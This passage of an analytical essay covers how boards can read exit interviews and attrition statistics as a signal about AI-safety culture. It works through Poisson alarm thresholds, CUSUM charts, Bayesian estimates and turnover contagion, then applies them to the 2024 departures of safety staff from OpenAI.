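An open question such as "Why are you leaving?" is a reasonable start, but it lets people give whichever reason is easiest to say. SHRM, the American association of HR managers, describes a departing employee whose HR officer believed she was tired of commuting. The employee then spent 20 minutes explaining what was wrong with the firm.

These questions are harder to answer with a pleasantry:

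1. In the past two years, did you raise a concern about a model, a test or a release? Whom did you tell, and what happened next?
2. Did you have a safety concern that you decided not to raise? What stopped you?
3. Did you see anyone skip or shorten a planned safety test, or leave a result out of what decision-makers saw?
4. When did you decide to leave, and what changed your mind about staying?
5. Which safety work will stop or slow down when you go, and who else can do it?
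6. Has anyone asked you to sign something, or told you something, that limits what you can say about the company?

Questions 1 and 3 produce claims that directors can compare with emails and test records. Question 2 may reveal concerns that aren't in any file. Everyone should get the same questions, including people who leave for better pay, because they may also have seen a skipped test.

It also helps to ask about specific kinds of misconduct. Giacalone and Knouse (1999), in *Willingness to Report Unethical Behavior in Exit Surveys*, found that business students' willingness to report unethical behaviour depended on its type. A single question about "ethical concerns" could therefore miss some misconduct.

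### Turning answers into themes

Six interviews might fill 60 pages of notes, and whoever summarises them can easily leave out the embarrassing parts. A fixed list of themes, with a written definition of each, makes this harder. The list can include both reasons for leaving and events such as "raised a safety concern and got no adequate reply". If the company adds a theme later, someone has to check the earlier interviews for it.

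The two people who classify the reasons for leaving can also read the notes separately and mark which themes appear in each interview. Suppose six departing safety staff give interviews. One person marks the theme "concerns that got no adequate reply" in interviews 1, 2 and 3, while the other marks it only in 1 and 2. They agree on five of the six interviews, or 83%.

Some of that agreement could be luck. The first coder says yes to half the interviews and the second to a third. If they were marking at random at those rates, both would say yes 17% of the time (½ × ⅓) and both would say no 33% of the time (½ × ⅔), so they would agree on 50%. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

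κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.83 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.67

Kappa is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. Kappa is very unstable with so few interviews. If the second coder had marked only interview 1, it would have been 0.33. A small team should calculate kappa over several years of interviews, and in the meantime list each disagreement and how the coders settled it.

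Coders also agree more often on one reason for leaving than on a full set. Campion's two coders had at least one reason in common for 92% of former employees, but chose exactly the same reasons for only 70%.

In the example, the coders reread interview 3, see that the complaint was about slow computers, and settle on a count of two. The full summary might look like this:

| Theme | Interviews mentioning it | Possible number among all eight leavers |
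|---|---|---|
| Excessive workload | 4 of 6 | 4 to 6 |
| Better pay elsewhere | 3 of 6 | 3 to 5 |
| Safety concern got no adequate reply | 2 of 6 | 2 to 4 |
| Saw a planned test shortened | 1 of 6 | 1 to 3 |

The last column allows for the two people who gave no interview, who may have been too busy or may have been the angriest of the eight. Six out of eight is a good response rate compared with the exit survey described in *Healthcare workforce mobility and organisational turnover in Sweden, 2014–2024*, which about 60% of leavers answered. Even so, the number of people whose concerns got no adequate reply could be double the number the company heard about.

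A summary of exit interviews should give the denominator for every percentage. In the University of New Mexico's *Exit Survey Campus Wide*, 353 of 776 leavers replied, and they cited supervision 51 times. The university reported this as 7% because it divided by all 711 reasons given. As a share of the people who replied, it would be 14%.

### When a summary gives people away

Reporting how many leavers made a complaint can identify them. If the summary mentions two complaints about biological testing, and only two of the eight leavers worked on those tests, their former manager will know who complained. A count of six out of six also identifies people, because everyone interviewed must have made the complaint.

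Readers can also work out who raised a theme by comparing reports. If the running total for a theme rises from two in June to three in September, and the company interviewed only one person in between, that person must have raised it.

How a company handles exit interview answers affects the quality of the data as well as the leavers' privacy. *The Use of Exit Interviews in the U.S Lodging Industry* (Deale, Stalcup and colleagues, 2008) describes earlier research which found that people gave their reasons more accurately when the company kept their answers confidential and reported them only in combined form.

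A company can help protect interviewees' anonymity by reporting a theme only after at least five people have mentioned it, combining interviews from several periods if needed to reach that number. These combined periods should not overlap, or readers could identify individuals by comparing one report with another. The threshold of five is a judgement. Even with it, if everyone interviewed mentions the same theme, readers will know what each person said, so the company should combine more periods before reporting.

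Pooling is slow, however. At two mentions a year, the theme "concerns that got no adequate reply" would not reach five mentions until the third year. That delay may be acceptable for complaints about workload, but a board can't wait that long to hear that someone shortened a safety test.

Serious claims need a separate route. With the leaver's permission, the interviewer can pass the details to one independent director, who can investigate without revealing the source. For example, the director could request the test records for every release that year, including the one the leaver mentioned. Executives who sit on the board should not see the interview notes.

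SHRM warns that data from one or two interviews is "really just anecdotal". That is true of opinions about morale, but one person's claim about a particular test can be enough to start an inquiry, because records may confirm or refute it. A few interviews can also reveal a wider problem if they agree. In a case described in Harvard Business Review, a financial company's 17-person department lost nine people in a year. The four who resigned all described the same failings in their manager. The company concluded that it had been promoting people for technical skill alone, and changed how it chose managers. The other five had transferred within the company, which is a good reason to also interview people who transfer out of safety work.

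Before each interview, the interviewer should explain who will see the notes and what can't be kept confidential, such as an immediate danger. If a departing employee's claim leads to an inquiry, the director should tell the employee the result. Few companies seem to act on what they hear in exit interviews. Fewer than a third of the executives whose companies held them could name a specific change that resulted.

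## Telling a pattern from chance in a small team

When three people leave a safety team of 30 in one quarter, directors have to decide whether something is wrong after hearing from only a few people. Arithmetic can help with part of that decision, because a team this small will sometimes lose several people in a quarter by chance.

### What ordinary turnover looks like

Suppose a company has 30 safety staff, replaces everyone who leaves, and has a base rate of 12% a year, which is the attrition it expects when nothing unusual is happening. SignalFire's retention figures imply about this rate at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The company should expect an average of 3.6 departures a year, or 0.9 a quarter, with none in some quarters and 2 or 3 in others.

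The Poisson distribution gives the chance of each count, assuming that departures happen independently of each other and at a steady average rate. If λ is the expected number, the chance of exactly k departures is:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

Here e is about 2.718, and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. For three departures the formula gives 0.407 × 0.729 ÷ 6, or 4.9%.

| Departures in a quarter | Chance of exactly this many | Chance of this many or more |
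|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.7% | 100% |
| 1 | 36.6% | 59.3% |
| 2 | 16.5% | 22.8% |
| 3 | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| 4 | 1.1% | 1.3% |

Three or more people leave in about 6% of quarters, so about 23% of ordinary years contain at least one of these quarters (1 − 0.937⁴). A director who serves for four years should expect to see one, even if the team is content. Such a quarter would look very bad in a board paper, because three departures is an annualized rate of 40%.

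Wainer (2007), in *The Most Dangerous Equation*, shows how often people mistake this kind of noise for a finding. The US counties with the lowest and highest rates of kidney cancer are both mostly rural and thinly populated. A single death is enough to move a county of 100 people from one end of the ranking to the other. Similarly, small schools are over-represented among both the best and the worst schools in Pennsylvania. Their presence among the best seemed to support breaking up large schools, and Wainer estimates that funders spent more than a billion dollars on the idea.

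Chance variation in a team's attrition rate shrinks with the square root of the team's size. A typical chance swing in annual attrition is about 6 percentage points for a team of 30 and 2 points for a team of 300. If a company ranks its teams by attrition, the safety team will therefore often be near the top or bottom just because it is small.

The company also has to update the expected count as it hires. If the team grows to 60, the company should expect 1.8 departures a quarter, and four or more people will leave in 11% of quarters even if nothing is wrong.

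### False alarms and missed alarms

A false alarm is one that goes off when the underlying rate has not changed. A missed alarm is a real change that the company fails to notice. Raising the alarm level reduces false alarms but leads to more missed ones. The table shows this for the team of 30, where a real change means that the true rate has doubled to 24% a year:

| Departures in a quarter that set off the alarm | Ordinary quarters with a false alarm | Ordinary years with at least one | Chance of catching a doubled rate in one quarter | Chance of catching it within a year |
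|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 64% | 54% | 95% |
| 3 | 6% | 23% | 27% | 72% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 5% | 11% | 37% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 1% | 4% | 14% |

An alarm set at four departures in a quarter produces a false alarm about once in 19 years. But if the true departure rate doubles, the alarm goes off in only 11% of quarters, so the company would wait more than two years on average to find out. The board also can't set the alarm between three and four departures, so it can't choose a false alarm rate of 3% of quarters.

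Hospitals face the same problem. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* gives the example of a hospital that treats seven patients, each with a 1.25% chance of a bad outcome. The hospital would have no bad outcomes 92% of the time. If the odds doubled, it would still have none 84% of the time.

How far directors should trust an alarm depends on how common real problems are. Suppose the true rate is doubled in 100 quarters out of 1,000. An alarm set at three would go off in 27 of those quarters and in 57 of the 900 ordinary ones, so about one alarm in three would be real. An alarm set at four would go off in 11 of the doubled-rate quarters and 12 of the ordinary ones, so only about half of its alarms would be real, even though its false alarm rate is just 1.3%.

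### Counting over a longer period

The simplest remedy is to count departures over the past 12 months instead of the past three. If 3.6 departures are expected in a year, eight or more will occur in only 3% of ordinary years, but in 43% of years when the rate has doubled. An alarm set at eight in a year therefore gives fewer false alarms than one set at four in a quarter, and detects a doubled rate more often. If the company recalculates the 12-month total every quarter, false alarms become more likely, occurring in between 3% and 12% of ordinary years.

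A 12-month total reacts slowly because it still includes the quiet months before the change. One quarter after the rate doubles, the chance of an alarm is only 9%. The NHS's *Making data count*, a guide for English hospital boards, gives a worse example. In the summer of 2021, a 12-month average of staff sickness appeared low while the monthly figures were above average. A company should put the quarterly counts next to the rolling total so directors can see when people left.

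The NHS guide recommends control charts, which mark the range within which a figure normally varies. Sandwell and West Birmingham NHS Trust (2024) used this approach in a report to its board to classify its monthly staff turnover as ordinary variation. One rule in the guide treats a run of about seven points above the average as a signal, because seven in a row would occur by chance only 0.8% of the time if each point were equally likely to fall above or below the average. The rule works less well for a small team. If a team averages 0.9 departures per quarter, every quarter with a departure is above average. That is 59% of quarters, so seven in a row would occur by chance 2.6% of the time. The guide also sets a minimum of 15 data points, which is nearly four years of quarterly counts.

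### A running total of excess departures

A CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a running total that grows when departures exceed an allowance and shrinks when they fall short of it, but never goes below zero. Each quarter the company calculates:

New total = old total + departures − allowance (or zero, if the result is negative)

Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues (2026), in *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts*, give the standard formula for the allowance, which depends on the expected count (λ₀) and the higher count the company wants to detect (λ₁):

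Allowance = (λ₁ − λ₀) ÷ ln(λ₁ ÷ λ₀) = (1.8 − 0.9) ÷ ln 2 = 1.3

Rounding this to 1.25 makes the sums easier. Suppose the company sets the alarm at a total of 3, and the next six quarters go like this:

| Quarter | Departures | Running total | Departures in past 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.75 | |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 | |
| 3 | 1 | 1.25 | |
| 4 | 2 | 2.00 | 7 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.75 | 7 |
| 6 | 2 | 3.50 | 7 |

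Eleven people have left in 18 months, about twice the expected 5.4. No quarter had three or more departures and no 12-month period had eight or more, so only the running total triggers an alarm. After investigating, the company would reset the total to zero.

The running total also gives the board a setting between three and four departures a quarter:

| Alarm | Average time between false alarms | Average time to notice a doubled rate |
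|---|---|---|
| Three in a quarter | 4 years | 11 months |
| Running total reaches 3 | 12 years | 17 months |
| Four in a quarter | 19 years | 28 months |

Seventeen months is still a long time if the problem is serious, but no method can make up for how little information a team of 30 produces.

These figures assume that the company knows the team's base rate, which it doesn't if the team is new. If seven people left in the first two years, the observed rate would be 11.7% a year, close to the assumed 12%, but a true rate anywhere from 5.5% to 22% could plausibly have produced it. At a true rate of 22%, an alarm set at four departures a quarter would go off falsely in 8.5% of quarters, compared with 1.3% at the assumed rate.

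Heidema and colleagues cite a recommendation to use at least 200 past periods, or 50 years of quarterly data. They propose instead calculating the alarm level as if the base rate were at the top of its plausible range. When they tested this on chikungunya infections among travellers returning from 86 countries, the adjustment cut false outbreak alarms from 12 to one, but it also cut correct ones from 14 to nine. A company can partly avoid this trade-off by estimating its base rate from a larger group with similar job prospects, such as its research engineers.

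### Pulling a small team's rate towards the base rate

Suppose six of the 30 people employed on 1 January leave during the year. That is a rate of 20%, but if the usual rate is 12%, some of the difference is probably chance. A Bayesian estimate allows for this by combining what the company believed beforehand with what it observed.

The company can express its earlier belief as a Beta distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible rate between 0% and 100%. Beta(3, 22) has an average of 3 ÷ 25, or 12%. It carries as much weight as having watched 25 people for a year and seen three leave. To update it, the company adds the six who left to the first number and the 24 who stayed to the second:

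Estimated rate = (3 + 6) ÷ (25 + 30) = 9 ÷ 55 = 16%

*Balance and Sequentiality in Bayesian Analyses*, a chapter of the textbook *Bayes Rules!*, shows that this is a weighted average of the earlier belief and the new data. Here the 12% gets a weight of 25 ÷ 55 and the observed 20% gets 30 ÷ 55. If 60 people had left a team of 300, the data would get far more weight and the estimate would be 19%. If nobody had left the team of 30, the estimate would be 5%, which is more sensible than 0%.

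After six departures, the company can calculate an 81% chance that the true rate is above 12%, but only a 7% chance that it is above 24%, up from 5% before the year began. Six departures are therefore decent evidence that the rate is somewhat high, but almost no evidence that it has doubled.

The weight given to the earlier belief is a judgement. A company that chose Beta(12, 88), as if it had already watched 100 people, would get an estimate of 14% from the same six departures. An executive who wanted a reassuring figure could choose a heavy weight after seeing the count, so the company should set the weight in advance. Even then, the estimate will understate the problem if this team is different from the others, so the board should also see the raw count.

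### Comparing a small team with a large one

Small numbers also make it hard to compare the safety team with research engineers. Suppose six of 30 safety staff left (20%), against 36 of 300 engineers (12%). The usual tests for comparing two percentages rely on approximations that become unreliable when the expected number of departures in one group is small.

Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation by counting the possible outcomes. It is like writing all 330 names on slips of paper, marking the 42 who left, and drawing 30 slips at random to be the safety team. About 16% of draws would include six or more leavers, so a gap this large could easily be due to chance.

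If safety staff were as likely to leave as engineers, a safety team of 30 would have about an 8% chance of losing at least seven people in a year and a 3% chance of losing at least eight. Researchers often treat a result with a probability below 5% as unlikely to be due to chance. By that standard, the team would have to lose eight people, or 27% of its staff, before the difference from the engineers' rate seemed unlikely to be chance. That is more than twice the engineers' rate.

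The same reasoning applies to the fast-growing team described earlier, which had 12 departures compared with 7.5 expected at the engineers' rates. Under a Poisson model with that average, 12 or more departures would occur about 8% of the time, and uncertainty about the engineers' own rates weakens the evidence slightly further. Directors should also ask how many comparisons management made. A company that tests six teams at the 5% level has up to a 26% chance of finding at least one that appears unusual, even if all six have the same underlying departure rate.

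With 30 people, the test would miss many real differences, so a result above 5% does not show that the two rates are equal. A board that waited for a result below 5% would usually act late.

### When colleagues follow one another

Everything so far assumes that one person's departure has no effect on anyone else's. This is doubtful in any team, especially one whose members work closely together and are being recruited by the same rivals. A rival may hire several people at once. Colleagues may also leave together to start a company, as Anthropic's co-founders did.

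*Turnover Contagion* (Felps, Mitchell and colleagues, 2009) tested whether coworkers influence a person's decision to quit. The researchers surveyed 8,663 employees in 1,037 departments of a US hospitality company and 234 employees at 45 branches of a bank. They measured how strongly each person's work and community tied them to the job ("embeddedness"), then recorded who quit over the next 18 months at the hospitality company and two years at the bank.

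People were less likely to quit when their colleagues were more embedded, after allowing for their own embeddedness and job satisfaction. When colleagues' embeddedness was one standard deviation higher, the chance of quitting in a year fell from 15.4% to 8.5% at the hospitality company and from 12.9% to 4.2% at the bank. At the bank, Felps and colleagues also asked about job hunting. Staff whose colleagues were updating résumés and going to interviews were more likely to leave, which accounted for much of the link between colleagues' embeddedness and quitting. But they acknowledge that they did not measure what anyone saw or heard a colleague do, so their evidence of contagion is indirect.

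Sajjadiani, Kammeyer-Mueller and Benson (2023), in *Who Is Leaving and Why?*, followed actual departures at 1,620 shops over 22 months. On average, each resignation led to 0.23 further resignations, each dismissal to 0.17, and each layoff to 2.2. High performers tended to follow other high performers out.

An effect of this size is enough to make the alarm levels unreliable. Suppose the team of 30 still averages 0.9 departures a quarter, but 23% of people who leave are followed by one colleague in the same quarter. Four or more people would then leave in 3.1% of quarters instead of 1.3%, and an alarm set at four would give a false alarm every eight years on average instead of every 19. In reality, some followers would leave in a later quarter, which would make the clusters smaller. A company can check its own records for clustering by comparing the variance of the quarterly counts with their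 average. The two should be about equal under a Poisson model, and a much larger variance suggests that people are leaving in groups.

It also matters who leaves. In *Is contagious turnover overrated?*, Stehlík (2026) analysed more than 2.7 million person-months of employment records and found that a colleague's resignation raised the risk of quitting by about 41% two months later. The effect was weaker in larger teams and had almost disappeared by the fifth month. When a direct manager resigned, the risk rose by 107% and was still 55% higher in the fifth and sixth months. If the normal risk is 1% a month, the resignation of the head of a 30-person team would lead to about one extra resignation over half a year, compared with about 0.2 at most for an ordinary member.

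Retail dismissals are a poor guide to dismissals of safety researchers. Sajjadiani told UBC Magazine, in *When employees leave their jobs, coworkers call it quits*, that dismissed shop workers had often been disruptive or not doing their share, and that good colleagues tended to stay longer after the dismissals. But dismissing a high performer without a clear reason made other high performers leave. OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni amid a public dispute about the reasons, so departures by other high performers seem the more likely pattern for its board to watch for.

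### Contagion or a shared cause

People may also leave together because they are reacting to the same thing. AlKetbi, Yam and colleagues (2025), in *Network Contagion in Financial Labor Markets*, used the licensing records of 121,883 finance professionals in Hong Kong. They found that people were 23% more likely to leave when over 30% of their colleagues had left in the previous six months. They call this contagion, but a firm that loses 30% of its staff in six months probably has problems that would make others leave anyway. Stehlík says his analysis can't separate the two explanations either. He suggests looking only at departures unrelated to the workplace, such as retirements.

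*How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger, Heining and Lazarus, 2024) compares about 34,000 German firms where a worker died unexpectedly with similar firms where nobody did. All had fewer than 30 employees. After a death, the remaining workers became more likely to stay, and their pay rose by about 0.6% in the following year, apparently because the firm now needed them more. Losing a colleague is therefore not enough in itself to drive people out. A resignation could have a different effect, because it suggests that better jobs exist elsewhere and may reflect a problem that everyone in the team has.

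*Reputation, Exposure, and Exit* (2026), a theoretical model of directors who resign after a scandal, combines the two explanations. One piece of bad news prompts some people to leave, colleagues learn more about the state of the organisation from those departures, and many more people leave than the news alone would have driven out. On this account, contagion makes a shared cause easier to see, because a problem that would have driven out one person drives out four.

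Suppose four testers resign in the same quarter because managers cut short a safety test. These resignations are not independent events, so the 1.3% figure does not apply. The board still has reason for concern, because the team has lost four testers and their shared reason for leaving is what the indicator is meant to find. If they had instead left for a joint offer from a rival, the evidence of a safety problem would be much weaker.

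The company should therefore report how many people left and how many separate causes it can identify. It can ask each person whether a colleague's departure affected their decision, and when they first heard about that departure. It is worth interviewing the remaining staff within weeks because, according to Stehlík's figures, most colleagues who follow do so within about four months.

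## Testing the indicator on OpenAI's 2024 departures

At least 18 people who worked on AI safety or related policy left OpenAI between February and November 2024. Several explained why, and outsiders counted the departures, so we can try the methods described so far on a real company.

### Who left and when

| 2024 | Person | Work at OpenAI | Exit | Reason given | Went to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
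| 15 February | William Saunders | Managed four researchers in Superalignment | Resigned | None at first; later, the company's approach to safety | – |
| By 12 April | Leopold Aschenbrenner | Superalignment researcher | Dismissed | Disputed | – |
| By 12 April | Pavel Izmailov | Reasoning researcher, earlier in safety | Dismissed | Alleged leak | – |
| April | Cullen O'Keefe | Policy researcher | Resigned | – | Institute for Law & AI |
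| April | Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher | Resigned | Lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly | – |
| 14 May | Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist, co-led Superalignment | Resigned | A personal project | Own company, Safe Superintelligence |
| 14 May | Jan Leike | Co-led Superalignment | Resigned | Safety had lost out to products | Anthropic |
| May to August | Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Todor Markov, Jonathan Uesato, Jeffrey Wu | AGI safety researchers | Resigned | – | Bills and Markov to Anthropic |
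| August | John Schulman | Co-founder | Resigned | To focus on safe AI | Anthropic |
| 25 October | Miles Brundage | Led AGI Readiness | Resigned | Freedom to publish, independence | Policy research outside the industry |
| 15 November | Lilian Weng | Led Safety Systems | Resigned | Wanted something new | Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up |
| Late November | Rosie Campbell | AGI Readiness researcher | Resigned | No place left for this work | A break |

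A dash marks an unconfirmed detail. Sutskever and Leike announced their resignations on 14 May. OpenAI did not announce the two dismissals, so the date given for them is that of *OpenAI reportedly fires two staff for information leaks* (Hemmadi, 2024). Saunders gave the date of his own resignation in a forum post under the name William S. Goldman's article lists the seven researchers grouped together but gives no dates for them.

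The table leaves out several people named on outsiders' lists. It also leaves out Aleksander Mądry, who stopped leading the Preparedness team in July but stayed at the company.

### The two team closures

When OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023, it gave the team four years to do its work and promised it 20% of the company's existing computing power (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*). Ten months later, on 17 May 2024, Fortune (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold its work into wider research. Sutskever and Leike had resigned three days earlier.

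The AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared OpenAI and the rest of the world were for AGI, closed in October when Brundage left. Brundage explained in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* that the team's economists moved under OpenAI's new chief economist and that the company spread everyone else across other teams. Some of the team's projects went to Mission Alignment, which OpenAI closed 16 months later.

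In May 2026, Campbell described the closure as a witness for Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI. OpenAI offered the staff other jobs, but Campbell saw none that involved the work she wanted to do, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). A Business Insider court report, republished by Sarkariforms, adds that about half the team left the company. The Mendocino Voice places both closures at the end of 2024, so Campbell may have misremembered some details, or reporters may have misheard them.

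Superalignment closed after its leaders resigned, so the closure can't have caused their resignations, though it may have caused some of the later ones that summer. AGI Readiness closed before Campbell left, and the closure was one of his reasons for leaving. A board looking at the last quarter of 2024 should therefore have treated that closure as a possible shared cause of several departures. Kokotajlo told Goldman that some of the remaining Superalignment staff were allowed to continue similar projects on other teams.

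### 47% against 6%

Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024. By his count, about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and about 16 remained, which makes about 14 departures, or 47%.

The best public comparison uses the letter supporting Sam Altman that most of OpenAI's employees signed in November 2023. A journalist asked Live Data Technologies, which tracks careers through public sources such as LinkedIn, how many of the 702 people named on a published copy had changed employer. Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s leadership is in upheaval, but overall turnover looks shockingly low* reported that 41 of them, or 6%, had done so by September 2024.

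This gap is too large to plausibly be due to chance. If the 30 safety staff had been as likely to leave as the 702 signatories, the probability of 14 or more leaving would have been about one in 500 million by Fisher's exact test.

The two figures cover different periods, and annualizing them widens the gap. The signatories had about ten months to leave, so 6% is about 7% a year. Kokotajlo described an exodus during 2024, so the safety staff's departures took place over eight months at most. With an average headcount of 23, the standard formula gives an attrition rate of 91% a year.

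If Live Data missed half of the departures because of outdated LinkedIn profiles, the signatories' figure would be 12%, still about a quarter of the safety group's.

### Whether the comparison is fair

Kokotajlo was not a neutral source. He had resigned in protest in April, and a few days before the interview he and Saunders wrote to a Californian senator to criticise OpenAI's opposition to an AI safety bill. He had also been gone for four months, so he must have relied partly on what friends at the company told him.

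Kokotajlo's count of departures is fairly easy to check, because the first 15 people in the table had all left by late August. His figure of 30 for the size of the safety group is harder to confirm. Leike had said in an earlier interview that the Superalignment team had about 20 people, so a total of 30 that included some governance researchers is plausible. The gap would disappear only if Kokotajlo had overlooked about 210 colleagues, since the group would have needed about 240 people for 14 departures to match the signatories' 6%.

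He is unlikely to have forgotten that many people, but a broader definition of safety work could add nearly as many. Weng's Safety Systems team, which built safeguards for current models, had more than 80 members when Weng left, according to News Minimalist's *OpenAI safety researcher Lilian Weng announces departure after seven years*. Its members were safety staff in most people's sense of the term, but Kokotajlo was counting people who worked on the long-term risks of AGI. Dividing the same 14 departures by larger groups gives much lower figures:

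| Group | People | Share leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's AGI safety staff | 30 | 47% |
| The same, plus Safety Systems | about 110 | 13% |
| A hypothetical wider group | 200 | 7% |

The last two percentages are too low because they assume that nobody else left. If the other 170 people in the hypothetical group had left at the signatories' rate, ten more would have gone, bringing the total to 24, or 12% of the group. That is still twice the signatories' rate, but it would have attracted far less attention than 47%.

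Kokotajlo also described his group after many of its members had gone. Someone listing a group from memory may include everyone who left, because their departures were memorable, but forget a few who stayed. If he forgot ten such people, counting them would reduce the share who left to 35%.

Another possible objection is that people who signed a letter supporting Altman were unusually loyal. Quartz noted that Leike, Aschenbrenner, Saunders, Kokotajlo and O'Keefe were all missing from the copy with 702 names. One outsider went further and matched every departure he could verify by late September 2024 with three versions of the list:

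| Employees | Number | Known to have left | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed before the letter first leaked | 505 | 24 | 4.8% |
| Signed later, among the 702 names | 197 | 13 | 6.6% |
| Not among the 702 names | 68 | 19 | 27.9% |

The 37 departures among signatories are close to Live Data's 41, which makes both counts somewhat more credible. The difference between early and late signatories could easily be chance, but people not on the list were about five times as likely to leave as people on it.

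This barely affects the comparison, because the missing people made up only 9% of staff. Adding them raises company-wide attrition to 7.3%. The outsider also identified 19 of the 56 leavers as members of Superalignment or people who worked closely with it. Of the roughly 740 other employees, 37 had left, or 5%.

Opposition to Altman may, however, help explain why the safety staff left. Of the 19 leavers missing from the list, 11 belonged to Superalignment or were close to it. The other eight, including a recruiter and an accountant, came from a group of at most 57, so at least 14% of that group had left. Not signing was therefore associated with leaving even outside safety work. Public data can't separate the effect of working on safety from the effect of distrusting Altman, and the two were probably connected for many of these people.

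Signatures are also an imperfect measure of loyalty. Campbell testified that she signed because she feared OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Some people were probably away that weekend, and the shared document kept crashing. About half of the 68 reportedly signed after the last public copy.

Outside turnover figures on AI companies do not separate out safety staff, so we cannot tell whether Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI lost them at the same rate as OpenAI in 2024. The comparison matters because at least four of the people in the table ended up at Anthropic. If Anthropic was hiring as many safety researchers from Google DeepMind, its appeal as an employer would explain more of OpenAI's losses.

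### Why they left

Three of the 16 people who resigned said publicly that they doubted OpenAI's handling of safety. Kokotajlo had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as it approached AGI. Saunders gave no reason when he left, but later said on a podcast that he had not wanted to work for the "Titanic of AI" (quoted in Tangermann, *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth*).

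Leike was the most senior of the three and made the most specific complaints. He wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities, that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. A later New Yorker investigation supports the last point. According to Tech Brew, it found that Superalignment received only 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware, after the company had promised it a fifth. The promise covered four years, so OpenAI could have argued that most of the computing power was still to come if it had not closed the team before the first year was over.

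Kokotajlo thought other departing employees were "individually giving up" as OpenAI concentrated on products. He described a chilling effect on anyone trying to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said the communications and lobbying departments had gained influence over what staff could publish. He admitted that he could not speak for everyone who had left.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It did not dispute the figures or address the claim about publishing, though a company could easily check such a claim by comparing the number of papers on AGI risk its staff submitted for approval with the number it released.

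Brundage partly supports Kokotajlo on this point. He wrote that OpenAI's limits on publishing had "become too much" for him, although he thought some limits were reasonable and had helped to write them. His other, milder reasons for leaving were that he wanted to be independent of the industry and felt he had done much of what he set out to do. He also thought that neither OpenAI nor any other developer was ready for AGI, but added that OpenAI's leaders would mostly agree. He encouraged people to work there.

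Office politics may also have contributed to his departure. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, points out that Brundage's job had narrowed over the years as OpenAI hired senior policy staff above or alongside him, and suggests that losing his economists may have been what finally led him to leave. This is speculation, and Brundage did not respond to Meyer's request for comment. OpenAI praised his plans and offered him funding and early access to its models. He had not decided whether to accept, because doing so might make him less independent.

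Sutskever said he was leaving for a personal project and was confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI. He then founded a company called Safe Superintelligence. His farewell is weak evidence that he was content, because OpenAI's exit agreements banned criticism at the time.

Weng's reasons look less connected to safety. She said she was "ready to reset and explore something new" after seven years and had great confidence in the team she was leaving, as quoted in AI News' *OpenAI Loses Key Safety Researcher Lilian Weng Amid Leadership Changes*. In the summer of 2026 she left Thinking Machines, and The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). People do not usually return to an employer they left because they feared it was reckless, although OpenAI or Weng's opinion of it could have changed in 20 months.

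Eight of the 16 people who resigned, including O'Keefe, left for unknown reasons. Schulman, Sutskever, Brundage, Weng and Campbell mainly gave reasons other than distrust of OpenAI's safety decisions. Between 19% (three of 16) and 69% (11 of 16) therefore left because they had lost trust. We can't tell whether the 2024 departures were a mass protest without making an assumption about why those eight people left.

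Observers have also disagreed about which departures count as protests. In one online exchange, a commenter thought that only one or two of the safety staff who had quit leading developers had left because of poor safety policies. Another counted about six people who had criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. A former OpenAI employee then said that distrust of the company's leaders had been a significant reason for leaving, but its safety policies had not. This person said they would have raised specific objections inside the company first if the policies had been the problem.

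The two counts are compatible because one covers policies and the other covers broader criticism. A board needs to know which problem it has, because it can have someone else compare a policy with what the company did. If staff distrust the chief executive, the board itself has to deal with that.

Only a year before these departures, OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to research on the risks of AGI. Losing people who did this research should have worried its board, unless the board had come to agree with those who doubted the risks. Goldman mentions Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun among the prominent AI researchers who considered the fear of AGI overhyped. If they were right, OpenAI lost little, but a board that shared their view should have ended the programme openly.

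### Aschenbrenner's dismissal

Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had dismissed Aschenbrenner and Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner later gave a different account in a podcast interview, which Transformer described in *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*.

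He said he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of board members, and OpenAI's human resources department gave him a formal warning for doing so. He said that when the company dismissed him some months later, it told him the memo was the reason he was being fired rather than warned again.

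The immediate cause of Aschenbrenner's dismissal was a document on safety and security that he had shared with outside researchers. He said that this was normal practice at the time and that he had removed anything sensitive. OpenAI reportedly objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028, which Aschenbrenner considered public knowledge. He also said that, before the dismissal, a company lawyer had asked whether he and his team were loyal to OpenAI. OpenAI did not respond to Transformer's request for comment.

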